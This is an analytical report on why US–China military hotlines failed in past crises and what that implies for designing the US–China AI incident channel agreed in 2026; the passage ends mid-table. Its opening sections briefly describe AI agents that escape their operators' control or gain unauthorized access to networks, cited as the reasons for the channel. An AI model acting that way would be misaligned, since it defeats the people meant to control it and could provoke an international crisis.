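# Lessons from US–China military hotline failures for designing AI incident channels

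## The AI incident channel and the military links before it

The US–China AI incident channel is a planned direct link through which the two governments would tell each other about serious artificial intelligence (AI) incidents. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create it in September 2026, during Xi's state visit to the United States. Officials had discussed beforehand the possibility of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision, escaping its operators' control. If an agent from one country got into the other's power grids or government networks, the affected country might take it for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack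 was under way.

A hotline is a standing direct link between two governments or militaries for use in a crisis. Washington and Moscow set up the best-known one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between the two capitals. The United States and China have set up several links since 1998, most of them between their armed forces. These often failed when someone tried to use them, because calls went unanswered or one side refused or suspended contact. Given these failures, the 2026 agreement raises the practical question of which features an AI channel would need to work in an emergency.

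### What the two governments agreed

Each government published its own account of the summit. The White House posted its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at about 11:30 p.m. Washington time on 25 September. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), in the Korea Times, quotes three of the fact sheet's sentences on AI. They announce a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange promised by November 2026, and state that the two countries agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

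The Chinese foreign ministry released a list of eight points the next day. In the English version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the seventh point is close to the American wording but uses "AI" wherever the White House wrote "SI". The state radio report 总台环球资讯广播's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026) reproduces the original Chinese sentence about the channel, which is even shorter. In it, the two sides agree to establish a *goutong qudao*, a channel of communication, for AI incidents. Neither government's passage on AI uses the word "hotline", which came from journalists and analysts.

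The American and Chinese accounts use different terms but appear to cover the same technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" ("SI"), which Trump prefers because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry, when asked about this, said it valued the American position and respected the American wording, and that the parties could discuss the matter further as AI developed. The ministry thus politely avoided adopting the term. Since the Trump administration uses "SI" for AI in general, the difference would cause trouble only if an official later argued that an incident involved ordinary AI and therefore fell outside a channel for super intelligence.

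The two governments have agreed that a channel will exist and that they will keep talking, but they have yet to decide almost everything about how it will operate.

Neither side has defined an incident. A working channel needs a notification threshold, the agreed level of seriousness at which one side must tell the other. The American negotiators had proposed one. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that they wanted an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security. Neither the fact sheet nor the Chinese list contains that phrase. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

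Specialists have since suggested very different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country, as agents built on OpenAI's models had done elsewhere earlier in the year. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that cause grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. The channel might carry messages every few weeks under Triolo's threshold but stay quiet for years under Chan's, in which case the first real message would reach people who had never handled one.

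No one has said who will staff the channel, either. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), an Arabic-language report on the fact sheet, notes that the White House named no agency to run the channel and described no procedure for operating it. A minister's private office would work very differently from a watch centre, where staff receive, acknowledge and pass on messages day and night. Triolo thought the job would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps inside the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. He also said that each government would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents.

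Neither account contains a time limit for answering, and Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained what kinds of notification each side would give. A worried government would probably want to know at least which system is involved, who operates it, whether the operator has stopped it and whether any official ordered what it did. Some of that is commercially or militarily sensitive, and Triolo expected the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect such information.

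American officials have also set limits from the outset. Trump said after the summit that he did not want to "integrate" American AI development with China's and wanted to keep the American lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a remark that Stan quotes. Neither statement rules out an incident channel, but they suggest that Washington will accept an exchange of warnings more readily than inspections or binding disclosure rules.

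### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

The channel came late in a slow process. The two governments held their previous official AI dialogue in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, according to Xiao's *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026). They then held no formal talks on AI for two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold such talks, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman did not mention an incident channel. By July the two sides were planning a first session for September, ahead of Xi's visit, according to a Reuters report cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

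That session was part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two economic teams, met in New York on 20 September. Lianhe Zaobao reports that they discussed an alert mechanism for major AI incidents that rise to the level of national security, and a proposal for a regular dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of consultations on "economic and trade issues".

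Arab48 reports that Bessent gave two examples of what a formal mechanism might cover: agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Neither government has ordered the harm in these cases, so both have some reason to explain themselves quickly. An intrusion that a government did order is a harder case, because the official at the other end would have a motive to say nothing or to lie. Nothing in the public record suggests that the negotiators tried to cover such intrusions.

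On 28 September the Chinese commerce ministry explicitly tied the AI dialogue to trade. According to *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, a report on the ministry's statement in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the dialogue is "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", led by He and Bessent. The ministry counted the consensus on AI among the results of that round of trade talks. This gives the dialogue two senior patrons who speak to each other often, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could also disrupt it. It is less certain that the channel itself will belong to the same mechanism, because the foreign ministry's list puts trade and AI under separate points.

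On 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, Bessent was still describing the channel as work in progress. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, he said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to establish the channel. According to a summary of the speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), he said that the two capitals were now setting up direct channels so that either could warn the other in good time of a serious AI-related event. "In good time" is the closest either government has come to offering a standard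 for speed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. AFP had expected them to try to bring the hotline closer to completion there. The next day, Bessent announced a different result on CNBC. He said both leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

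This understanding is thinly documented. According to VOA, it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays from Xinhua, Xi urged both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", a broader formula that does not mention military operations. The reports from Shenzhen add very little about the channel. Bloomberg's account, in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, describes the dialogue between Bessent and He as a place where the two countries can notify each other of AI threats. This blurs an important practical difference between a dialogue, which meets on dates officials have arranged, and an incident channel, which has to work when no meeting is scheduled.

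*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, and that their teams had met several times, in person and online, to settle the agenda and the list of participants. The date is somewhat uncertain because only one newspaper reported it. A news search found no report that the session took place or that any decision was made about the channel. The Korea Times had interpreted "the next exchange" in the fact sheet as the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case the promise had already been kept, at least formally. The published accounts of November give no opening date for the channel and do not identify the office at either end.

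### The older links

The AI channel will join a set of arrangements that the two governments built up between 1998 and 2015.

| Year | Link | Who is at each end | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Leaders' line | The two presidents and their offices | Secure calls between heads of state |
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | Delegations of officers from the two militaries | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air |
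| 2008 | Defense Telephone Link (DTL) | The two defence ministries | Calls between senior defence officials |
| 2014 | Two memoranda on military confidence-building | The two defence ministries and their forces | Notice of major military activities; rules for encounters at sea and in the air |
| 2015 | Annexes to the memoranda | The same | Rules for encounters between aircraft; procedures for communicating in a crisis, using the DTL |
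| 2015 | Cyber contact | The US Justice and Homeland Security departments; Chinese police and security ministries | Raising problems with requests for help against cybercrime |

Only the leaders' line, the DTL and the cyber contact are hotlines in the strict sense. The MMCA provides meetings, while the 2014 memoranda provide rules and advance notices. The AI channel, as Bessent describes it, would combine two functions that the older arrangements mostly kept separate. It would carry notifications, as the 2014 memorandum on military activities does, and it would have to carry them at short notice, as a telephone line does. It is most similar in subject to the cyber contact, which also dealt with intrusions of uncertain origin and ran through civilian ministries.

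A further military arrangement may follow. The Chinese foreign ministry announced at the end of its September list that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible. The White House left this out of its fact sheet. UDN's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that neither the Pentagon nor the US Indo-Pacific Command had confirmed the agreement as of 27 September. Beijing did not say whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for the existing ones or define the events that trigger consultation.

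World Journal's *北京稱中美將簽軍事備忘錄 沒說是否建立新熱線 華府未證實* also cites unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the two sides were seeking contact at three levels: presidents, ministers and front-line commanders. The most important link would be a direct one between the Indo-Pacific Command and China's Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for operations facing Taiwan. The heads of those two commands had met in Canada in late August, ending a two-year gap in contacts at that level.

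According to UDN's report, for such a memorandum to be worth having, the two sides would need to agree on specific procedures, name officials with the authority to talk, and find a way to keep contact going through political disputes. The AI channel also lacks these. The two militaries have had agreements for nearly three decades, but the people who follow them still treat these questions as unsettled.

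### Three design features and five kinds of failure

Proposals for better crisis links tend to rely on one or more of three features, each of which would require the two governments to give up something different.

Political insulation means arrangements intended to keep a channel open when the wider relationship breaks down. The two governments might promise in writing not to suspend the channel as a protest. They could also house it in an office whose other business rarely causes offence, or send a test message every week so that stopping would be noticed. These arrangements can't force a government to reply, even if it has signed a promise, but they can discourage silence or remove occasions for it. An AI channel inside the trade mechanism would begin with little political insulation.

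Pre-delegated authority is permission, given before any crisis, for a named official to answer and to say certain things without asking superiors. A government can grant the first permission without the second. An officer allowed only to answer can confirm that a message has arrived, while one also allowed to speak could tell the other side within minutes that the government did not order the intrusion and that the company running the system is trying to shut it down. Leaders have reasons to be sparing with the second permission, since a mistaken assurance could be worse than none. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that if an event touched nuclear command-and-control systems, communication should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. In such a case, the official would use the delegated authority until the leaders could speak to each other.

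Working-level technical contact means regular direct exchange between specialists below the political level. For AI, these might be engineers at the two countries' testing institutes who have agreed in advance how to describe an agent's behaviour and which records would help to trace it. Without such contact, two duty officers with full authority to speak could still fail to work out whether the traffic one sees comes from the system the other is describing. The preparatory meetings that UDN reported in November are working-level contact of a kind, but the teams were arranging a dialogue within the trade mechanism, and the newspaper did not say that technical specialists took part.

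Failure also needs defining, because "the hotline failed" can describe different events. A link is *unanswered* when a call or message gets no response within the time the sender can wait. The sender then cannot tell whether the other side is deliberately silent or nobody was there to respond. A link is *refused* when the other side responds by declining the call or meeting, so the sender knows that somebody received the request and made a decision.

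A link is *suspended* when one government announces that it is stopping contact for a period, usually in protest at something unrelated to the link. Suspension happens before anyone tries to call, and it can affect regular meetings as well as phone lines. Cancelled meetings attract less notice than a suspended phone line, but they may do more damage over time if the people who would have met lose touch.

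The remaining two kinds are harder to see from outside because someone does reply. A link is *answered too late* when the reply arrives after the decision it should have informed. The acceptable delay depends on the event. A reply after twelve hours might be quick enough for a collision at sea where both ships have withdrawn, but useless while an agent is still spreading through a network. A link is *answered without content* when the reply contains nothing that helps the caller judge what is happening, such as a bare acknowledgement or a restatement of the government's public position.

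One episode can fit more than one of these descriptions, as when a government suspends a link and then refuses a request to reopen it. The descriptions also cover only what the caller experienced. An American official's call would have gone unanswered if Beijing had decided to say nothing, or if the Chinese officer on duty had wanted to reply but was waiting for permission. Insulating the channel from politics might help in the first case but would not help in the second.

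## How the military links performed in crises

Most of the evidence that US–China crisis links fail comes from four episodes: the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a mid-air collision in 2001, Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the shooting down of a Chinese balloon in 2023. Each time, American officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and got no answer, a late answer or a refusal. The two sides did get through to each other on several less famous occasions.

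The US and Chinese governments had no direct military line before 1998. When Admiral Joseph Prueher, the head of US Pacific Command, visited China in December 1997, a Chinese naval officer asked him what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. "I remember wishing I had your telephone number," Prueher replied, according to the Congressional Research Service study *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014). Less than four years later, Prueher was ambassador in Beijing and had the numbers, but nobody answered when he called.

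### The Belgrade embassy bombing, May 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, already 8 May in Beijing, American aircraft in NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring 20 others, according to History.com's *President Clinton apologizes to Chinese leader for embassy bombing*. President Bill Clinton wanted to tell President Jiang Zemin that the bombing had been a mistake. The two men had announced a presidential hotline less than two years earlier so that they could, in Clinton's words, "confer at a moment's notice". Clinton could not get through to Jiang that weekend, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999).

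Written messages still got through. Clinton sent Jiang a letter of regret and condolence on 9 May, according to a chronology by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 10 May the ministry announced that China was suspending high-level military exchanges and the human rights dialogue. According to the ministry, China also postponed arms control talks. When reporters at a White House briefing asked whether Jiang was snubbing the president, the spokesman answered that Clinton had offered to talk "when President Jiang is ready" and that the next move was Jiang's.

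Jiang spoke to Clinton on the night of 14 May, six days after the bombing (Beijing time) and one day after addressing a rally to welcome the embassy staff home. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000) that Clinton requested the call and promised an investigation. The White House called the conversation "constructive", according to a Reuters report summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 14 May, 1999* (1999).

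It is hard to establish whether Beijing refused the first request or left it unanswered, because the White House spokesman avoided the question. Beijing did announce that it was suspending military exchanges. The leaders' first conversation came after a six-day delay, but they used the line again only nine weeks later. On 18 July, after Taiwan's president had described relations with the mainland as those between states, Clinton asked for another call and Jiang took it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Solemn Position of the Chinese Government on the Taiwan Question*, describes a "candid" exchange in which Clinton reaffirmed that American policy had not changed. Accounts of hotline failure rarely mention this second call, even though it concerned Taiwan.

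### The EP-3 collision, April 2001

At 9:07 a.m. on 1 April 2001, a Chinese navy fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese naval airfield on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) gives the fullest official timeline.

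Two arrangements existed on paper, the leaders' line and the MMCA. Kan points out that the MMCA contained no agreement on communication during a crisis. The defence ministries had no direct telephone line, so the first attempts at contact went through the American embassy. Prueher tried the foreign ministry on the morning of the collision and found that it was not accepting calls. Its officials contacted him at about nine in the evening and asked to see him at once, he recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), a collection of interviews and memoirs. The ministry had been silent for nearly 12 hours. By around noon in Beijing, CNN was already leading its news with the collision, while the State Department still had no word on the crew's condition, according to an American diplomat's account in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016).

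Participants disagree about how long the silence lasted. Jim Moriarty, then the embassy's political counsellor, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II* (2026) that the Chinese took three days to respond. Prueher's account has better support. Tang, China's foreign minister at the time, also writes in his memoir, *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009), that a Chinese diplomat met Prueher on the day of the collision. Beijing's first public statement, which the Congressional Research Service puts about 13 hours after the collision, is consistent with that timing. Moriarty was probably thinking of Prueher's first meeting with Tang, who was in France on 1 April, landed in Beijing on the morning of 3 April and received Prueher on 4 April.

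Neal Sealock, the American defence attaché, told The Wire China that when he tried to call his Chinese military contacts, "everyone was gone". He reached the crew at around midnight on 3 April, some 63 hours after the collision. Dennis Wilder, who ran China analysis at the Central Intelligence Agency, told the same publication that the White House was frustrated because Jiang, his foreign minister and his defence minister all declined to come to the phone.

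Some information did reach the Americans on the first day. Admiral Dennis Blair, Prueher's successor at the Pacific Command, said on 1 April that American representatives had contacted Chinese officials, who told them that the crew were safe. President George W. Bush said the next day that Washington had "been in contact with the Chinese Government", but complained that China had not responded promptly to his request for access to the crew (Bush, 2001, *Remarks on the United States Navy Surveillance Aircraft Incident*). So the calls went unanswered for about half a day, and for two more days the Americans got answers without much content. Prueher's first meeting consisted largely of accusations and a demand for an apology. Years later, Chinese participants at a seminar told Blair that officials in Beijing had not yet worked out what to do at the time.

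Diplomats, rather than any hotline, ended the crisis. Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote to Vice Premier Qian Qichen through the Chinese ambassador in Washington on 4 April, and the two sides then exchanged drafts of an American statement of regret. When Prueher suspected that the foreign ministry was not passing on his points accurately, he turned to two men close to Jiang, whom he had taken care to meet before the collision. He delivered the agreed letter on 11 April, and the crew flew out the next morning. Beijing chose to put its foreign ministry in charge of the follow-up talks on 18 and 19 April rather than use the MMCA.

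The United States then imposed its own restrictions on contact. A Defense Department memo of 30 April outlined a suspension of military exchanges, but the White House objected, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld decided to approve contacts case by case. He resumed the regular defence talks only in late 2002, according to Kan. The United States had gone further in 1989, when it suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown.

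### From a new line to cancelled talks

During a visit by Defense Secretary Robert Gates in November 2007, China agreed to a telephone link between the defence ministries, which became the DTL. Later that month it refused to let American minesweepers in distress, and then an aircraft carrier, call at Hong Kong. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) suspended military exchanges in October 2008 and again in January 2010, each time after the US president had notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan. Kan quotes the Pentagon as calling these cycles "continued politicization". The suspensions interrupted meetings at which officers might have got to know each other, but they did not test the phone line because neither coincided with a collision or an attack.

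The Carnegie Endowment (2021) saw a pattern in China's suspension of crisis communication channels during the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis, after the Belgrade bombing and after the EP-3 collision. China suspended channels again in 2022.

Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022, and China responded with large military exercises around the island. Both the DTL and the leaders' line existed at the time. Politico reported that week, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese military leaders had not returned several calls from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Neither government published a call log, so the evidence for the unreturned calls is much weaker than the evidence for what followed.

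On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it was cancelling a planned conversation between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the MMCA. It did not list the DTL, so the telephone link formally remained in place, although nobody was returning calls on it. Austin met the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia that November, so the ministers were out of contact for about three and a half months. The cancelled talks took much longer to resume.

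### The balloon, February 2023

A Chinese high-altitude balloon crossed the United States in the first days of February 2023. Washington called it a surveillance craft, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. Diplomats on the two sides were still talking. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said on 3 February that he had spoken that morning to Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, to postpone his visit to Beijing. On 4 February, an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina.

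The Pentagon asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei "immediately after taking action", its spokesman, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, said in a statement printed by the South China Morning Post. New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023) gave the same account on 7 February. On 9 February, China's defence ministry confirmed that it had declined the call. A ministry spokesman said the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for an exchange between the militaries, so China "did not accept" the proposed call, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

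This is the best-documented failure of the four because the caller and the recipient agree that the call was refused. Even so, The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reported a month later that Austin had called on a special hotline and that "the call went unanswered". The difference matters because more staff or better equipment at the receiving end would not have changed a minister's decision to refuse the call.

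Wilder has also said that President Joe Biden asked for contact with Xi Jinping many times during the episode and never got it. He gave no source, and the White House did not publicly describe repeated requests. The two presidents did not speak again until they met that November. Blinken and Wang met in Munich two weeks after the shootdown. Contact between the defence ministers stayed frozen the longest, and Austin had no substantive conversation with a Chinese defence minister until April 2024. During the freeze, Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, pointed out that Beijing had agreed to set up hotlines with Vietnam and the Philippines, as Delaney reported in *China should set up US communication channels like it offered other countries*.

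### The contacts that worked

General Milley spoke to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and again on 8 January 2021. The calls became public through a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, journalists who described them as secret. Milley gave a different account under oath to the Senate Armed Services Committee in September 2021. He said that American intelligence suggested the Chinese feared an American attack, and that the defence secretary, Mark Esper, had instructed him to make the October call to reassure them. Eight people sat in on the October call and eleven on the January call.

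According to Milley's testimony, the Chinese asked for the second call on 31 December, six days before the riot at the US Capitol, although the call is widely remembered as a response to the riot. In this case, it was China's government that was nervous and waited eight days to speak with the other side's top officer. Relations were very poor during both calls, after a year of disputes over trade and the pandemic, so bad relations alone did not close this channel.

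The most thorough repair began on 15 November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to resume military communication, including the three sets of talks that Beijing had cancelled in August 2022. The countries' top military officers held a video call on 21 December. Defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, about 17 months after Beijing cancelled them, and an MMCA working group met in April, about 20 months after the cancellation.

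The theatre commanders were the last to talk. Admiral Samuel Paparo of the Indo-Pacific Command (formerly the Pacific Command) spoke by video link to General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theater Command on 9 September 2024, or 10 September in Beijing. It was the first such conversation, 25 months after Beijing cancelled the one originally planned. Wu's command covers the South China Sea, and the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, did not take part.

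On 25 September 2024 the PLA fired an intercontinental ballistic missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean in more than four decades. A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed that the United States had received advance notice and called this a step in the right direction. No agreement between the two countries required Beijing to give that notice. Japan's government said it had received none from the Chinese military. The test shows that China will sometimes volunteer a warning about a dangerous event, though it had scheduled this one itself and could describe it beforehand.

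| Date and event | Link | Who contacted whom | Delay | Outcome | How contact resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999: Belgrade embassy bombing | Leaders' line | Clinton sought Jiang | 6 days | Unanswered or refused; China suspended military exchanges | Presidents' call on 14 May |
| July 1999: dispute over Taiwan | Telephone between the presidents | Clinton to Jiang | Not published | Answered | No break |
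| April 2001: EP-3 collision | Leaders' line, MMCA; in practice, the US embassy's telephones | Embassy to the foreign ministry and the PLA | About 12 hours to a reply; about 63 to see the crew | Unanswered, then answered without much content | Meetings from 1 April; agreed letter on 11 April |
| October 2020: Chinese fear of an attack | Arranged call between top officers | Milley to Li | Not published | Answered | No break |
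| January 2021: the same fear | Arranged call between top officers | Li's side asked for Milley | 8 days | Answered | No break |
| August 2022: Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | DTL and three sets of talks | Austin and Milley to their counterparts, by press accounts | Over 3 months between defence ministers; 17 to 25 months for the talks | Calls reportedly unanswered; China suspended the talks | Ministers' meeting in November 2022; talks during 2024 |
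| February 2023: balloon shootdown | Secure call between defence ministers | Austin to Wei | Refusal within 3 days | Refused | Diplomats met within 2 weeks; defence ministers spoke in April 2024 |
| November 2023: leaders' summit | Military talks and calls | Biden and Xi in person | First call after 5 weeks | Restored | Steps up to September 2024 |
| September 2024: theatre commanders | Arranged video call | Paparo and Wu | Scheduled | Answered | First call of its kind |
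| September 2024: missile test | Advance notice | China to the United States | None; notice came before the launch | Delivered | No break |

### How far the record can be trusted

Campbell made the best-known complaint about these links in 2021. The South China Morning Post's *China watches for changes to US’ Taiwan policy after Kurt Campbell’s comments* quotes him as saying that the United States had a hotline to China, but that "the couple of times we've used it" it had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". Campbell had held senior posts on Asia under two presidents and may well have known of calls that never became public. But he did not say which line he meant or when it rang, and his remark does not closely match any documented case. The unanswered calls of 2001 went to ministry offices over ordinary telephones, and the DTL cases in the table came after he spoke. His description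 is best treated as a well-placed official's claim and not counted as two further failures.

The number of cases is very small. Two of the four well-known breakdowns happened before the defence ministries had a telephone line. The only evidence against the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) is a press report from August 2022 and China's refusal of a call in February 2023. These came within six months of each other, under the same two presidents and defence ministers, and a different pair of governments might have behaved differently.

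Most of the testimony is also American. The interviews about 2001 are largely with former US officials speaking 25 years later, and the disagreement between Prueher and Moriarty shows how much memories of the same week can differ. The Chinese evidence is mainly official statements and Tang's memoir, which defends Beijing's conduct throughout. These sources are still useful for dates, and they are especially credible when a ministry admits something its critics fault it for, as the defence ministry did in 2023.

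Failures also get more publicity than successes. When Beijing declines a call, the Pentagon has reason to announce it and newspapers have reason to report it. A routine call, such as the one in July 1999, gets a short notice on a ministry's website, and a test call may not be announced at all. Since neither government publishes how often it has used these lines, nobody can calculate a failure rate.

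The sample is also skewed because Beijing presented itself as the injured party in all four breakdowns, citing the loss of an embassy, a pilot or an airship, or a violation of its sovereignty. The record contains no clear case in which China knew it had caused an accident and received an urgent call asking for an explanation. The closest case is the days before the United States shot down the balloon, when Chinese diplomats were still taking calls.

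The evidence supports some conclusions despite these limits. In none of the accounts was the equipment the cause. Where the evidence is good enough to identify a cause, people at the receiving end either had not decided what to say or had decided not to talk, so a better telephone would have changed little. Diplomats resumed contact sooner than defence ministers or presidents did. In 2001 an assistant minister saw the ambassador within half a day, while Jiang stayed off the phone throughout the crisis, and in 2023 the two countries' top diplomats met 14 months before the defence ministers next spoke.

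The successful contacts all involved advance planning. Staff arranged Milley's calls and the theatre commanders' conversation beforehand, and the missile notice concerned a launch that China had planned. The public record contains no confirmed case of one side calling the other without warning during a military emergency and getting a useful answer within the hour, though such calls may have happened in secret. An AI incident channel would need to handle unplanned emergency calls, and the older links offer no proven example to copy.

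## The view that Beijing chose silence

The simplest explanation of the failed calls is that the equipment worked and China's leaders decided not to use it, whether to show displeasure, to put the blame on Washington or to punish the United States for something it had done. If that is right, an AI incident channel would need protection from a political decision to close it.

Beijing's own statements are the best evidence for this view. After the balloon shootdown in 2023, the defence ministry explained why it had declined the American call. In August 2022, the foreign ministry published a numbered list of the talks it was stopping. Officials who didn't know what to say would have had little reason to issue either statement. The view is weaker for the first hours of a sudden accident, such as the 2001 collision, when officials may have lacked permission to speak.

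### The Chinese case against hotlines

Chinese officials usually argue about what causes emergencies rather than against talking during them. American warships and reconnaissance aircraft regularly operate near China's coast, while Chinese forces rarely operate near the American mainland, so Beijing holds that most of the danger would disappear if the Americans stayed away. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, made this argument bluntly in June 2023 at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly security conference in Singapore. He asked why all the incidents happened near China and advised other countries to "mind your own business". China had turned down a meeting between Li and Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, at the same conference.

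One objection to hotlines is therefore that a call an hour after a collision would focus on limiting the damage and leave fault for later, when the pressure on Washington would have eased. Beijing wants to settle responsibility first, which is why Prueher heard mostly accusations at his first meeting in 2001. Michael Swaine, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, edited *Managing Sino-American Crises* (2006) with the Chinese scholar Zhang Tuosheng. He points to a maxim from Mao Zedong's time that one should act on just grounds, to one's own advantage and with restraint. A leader who follows it has to establish the just grounds early, and an apology from the other side does that better than a joint effort to calm things down.

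Chinese critics also object that a safety link encourages risky operations. People explaining this position often compare a hotline to a seat belt that leads the driver to speed. If American commanders expect to settle any accident by telephone, they may send aircraft closer to the coast, whereas fear of an uncontrollable accident might keep them away. Qin Gang, then foreign minister, used a related image in March 2023 when he said that if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path, "no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing". "Guardrails" was the Biden administration's word for crisis links and similar arrangements.

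The record gives little support to this argument about what economists call moral hazard, though the reasoning is coherent. American reconnaissance flights near Hainan were already routine in 2001, seven years before the two defence ministries agreed on a telephone line. Beijing has also agreed to set up hotlines with Vietnam and the Philippines, which suggests that it does not object to hotlines as such. China has by far the largest fleet in those disputes, so if hotlines encourage risk-taking there, they mainly encourage Chinese captains.

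The silence does not seem to come from a different theory of crises either. In *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China* (2016), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston studied Chinese writing on the subject and found that Chinese specialists had adopted many of the rules in the Western literature, including the advice to keep communicating with an opponent. Some Chinese military writing stresses seizing the initiative early, which is in tension with that advice.

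Both Chinese objections could reappear in an AI emergency. Beijing might want Washington to accept responsibility for an escaped American agent before discussing how to stop it. It could also argue that a quick way to explain accidents lets American companies take more risks. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that China would enter AI talks with a strong argument of this kind, since American companies are leading the push towards systems that nobody fully understands. The second objection is weaker for AI than at sea because China's own companies also build powerful agents, so Beijing could easily be the government that needs its call answered.

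### Suspension as a sanction

China has also stopped talks unrelated to the dispute. Besides the three military contacts, the foreign ministry's list of 5 August 2022 had five civilian items. China ended cooperation on returning illegal migrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs, and suspended talks on climate change. Cutting these off was useful as a penalty because Washington wanted them, above all Chinese help against the trade in ingredients for fentanyl, a synthetic opioid.

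In July 2024 Beijing suspended consultations on arms control and non-proliferation in response to American arms sales to Taiwan. The foreign ministry said the sales had damaged the political atmosphere for the consultations, much as the defence ministry had complained about the atmosphere after the balloon incident. Diplomats ran these consultations, and the two militaries kept talking during the suspension.

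| Dispute | What Beijing stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022: Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Three military contacts; cooperation on migrants, criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs; climate talks | Economic talks, which were not on the list |
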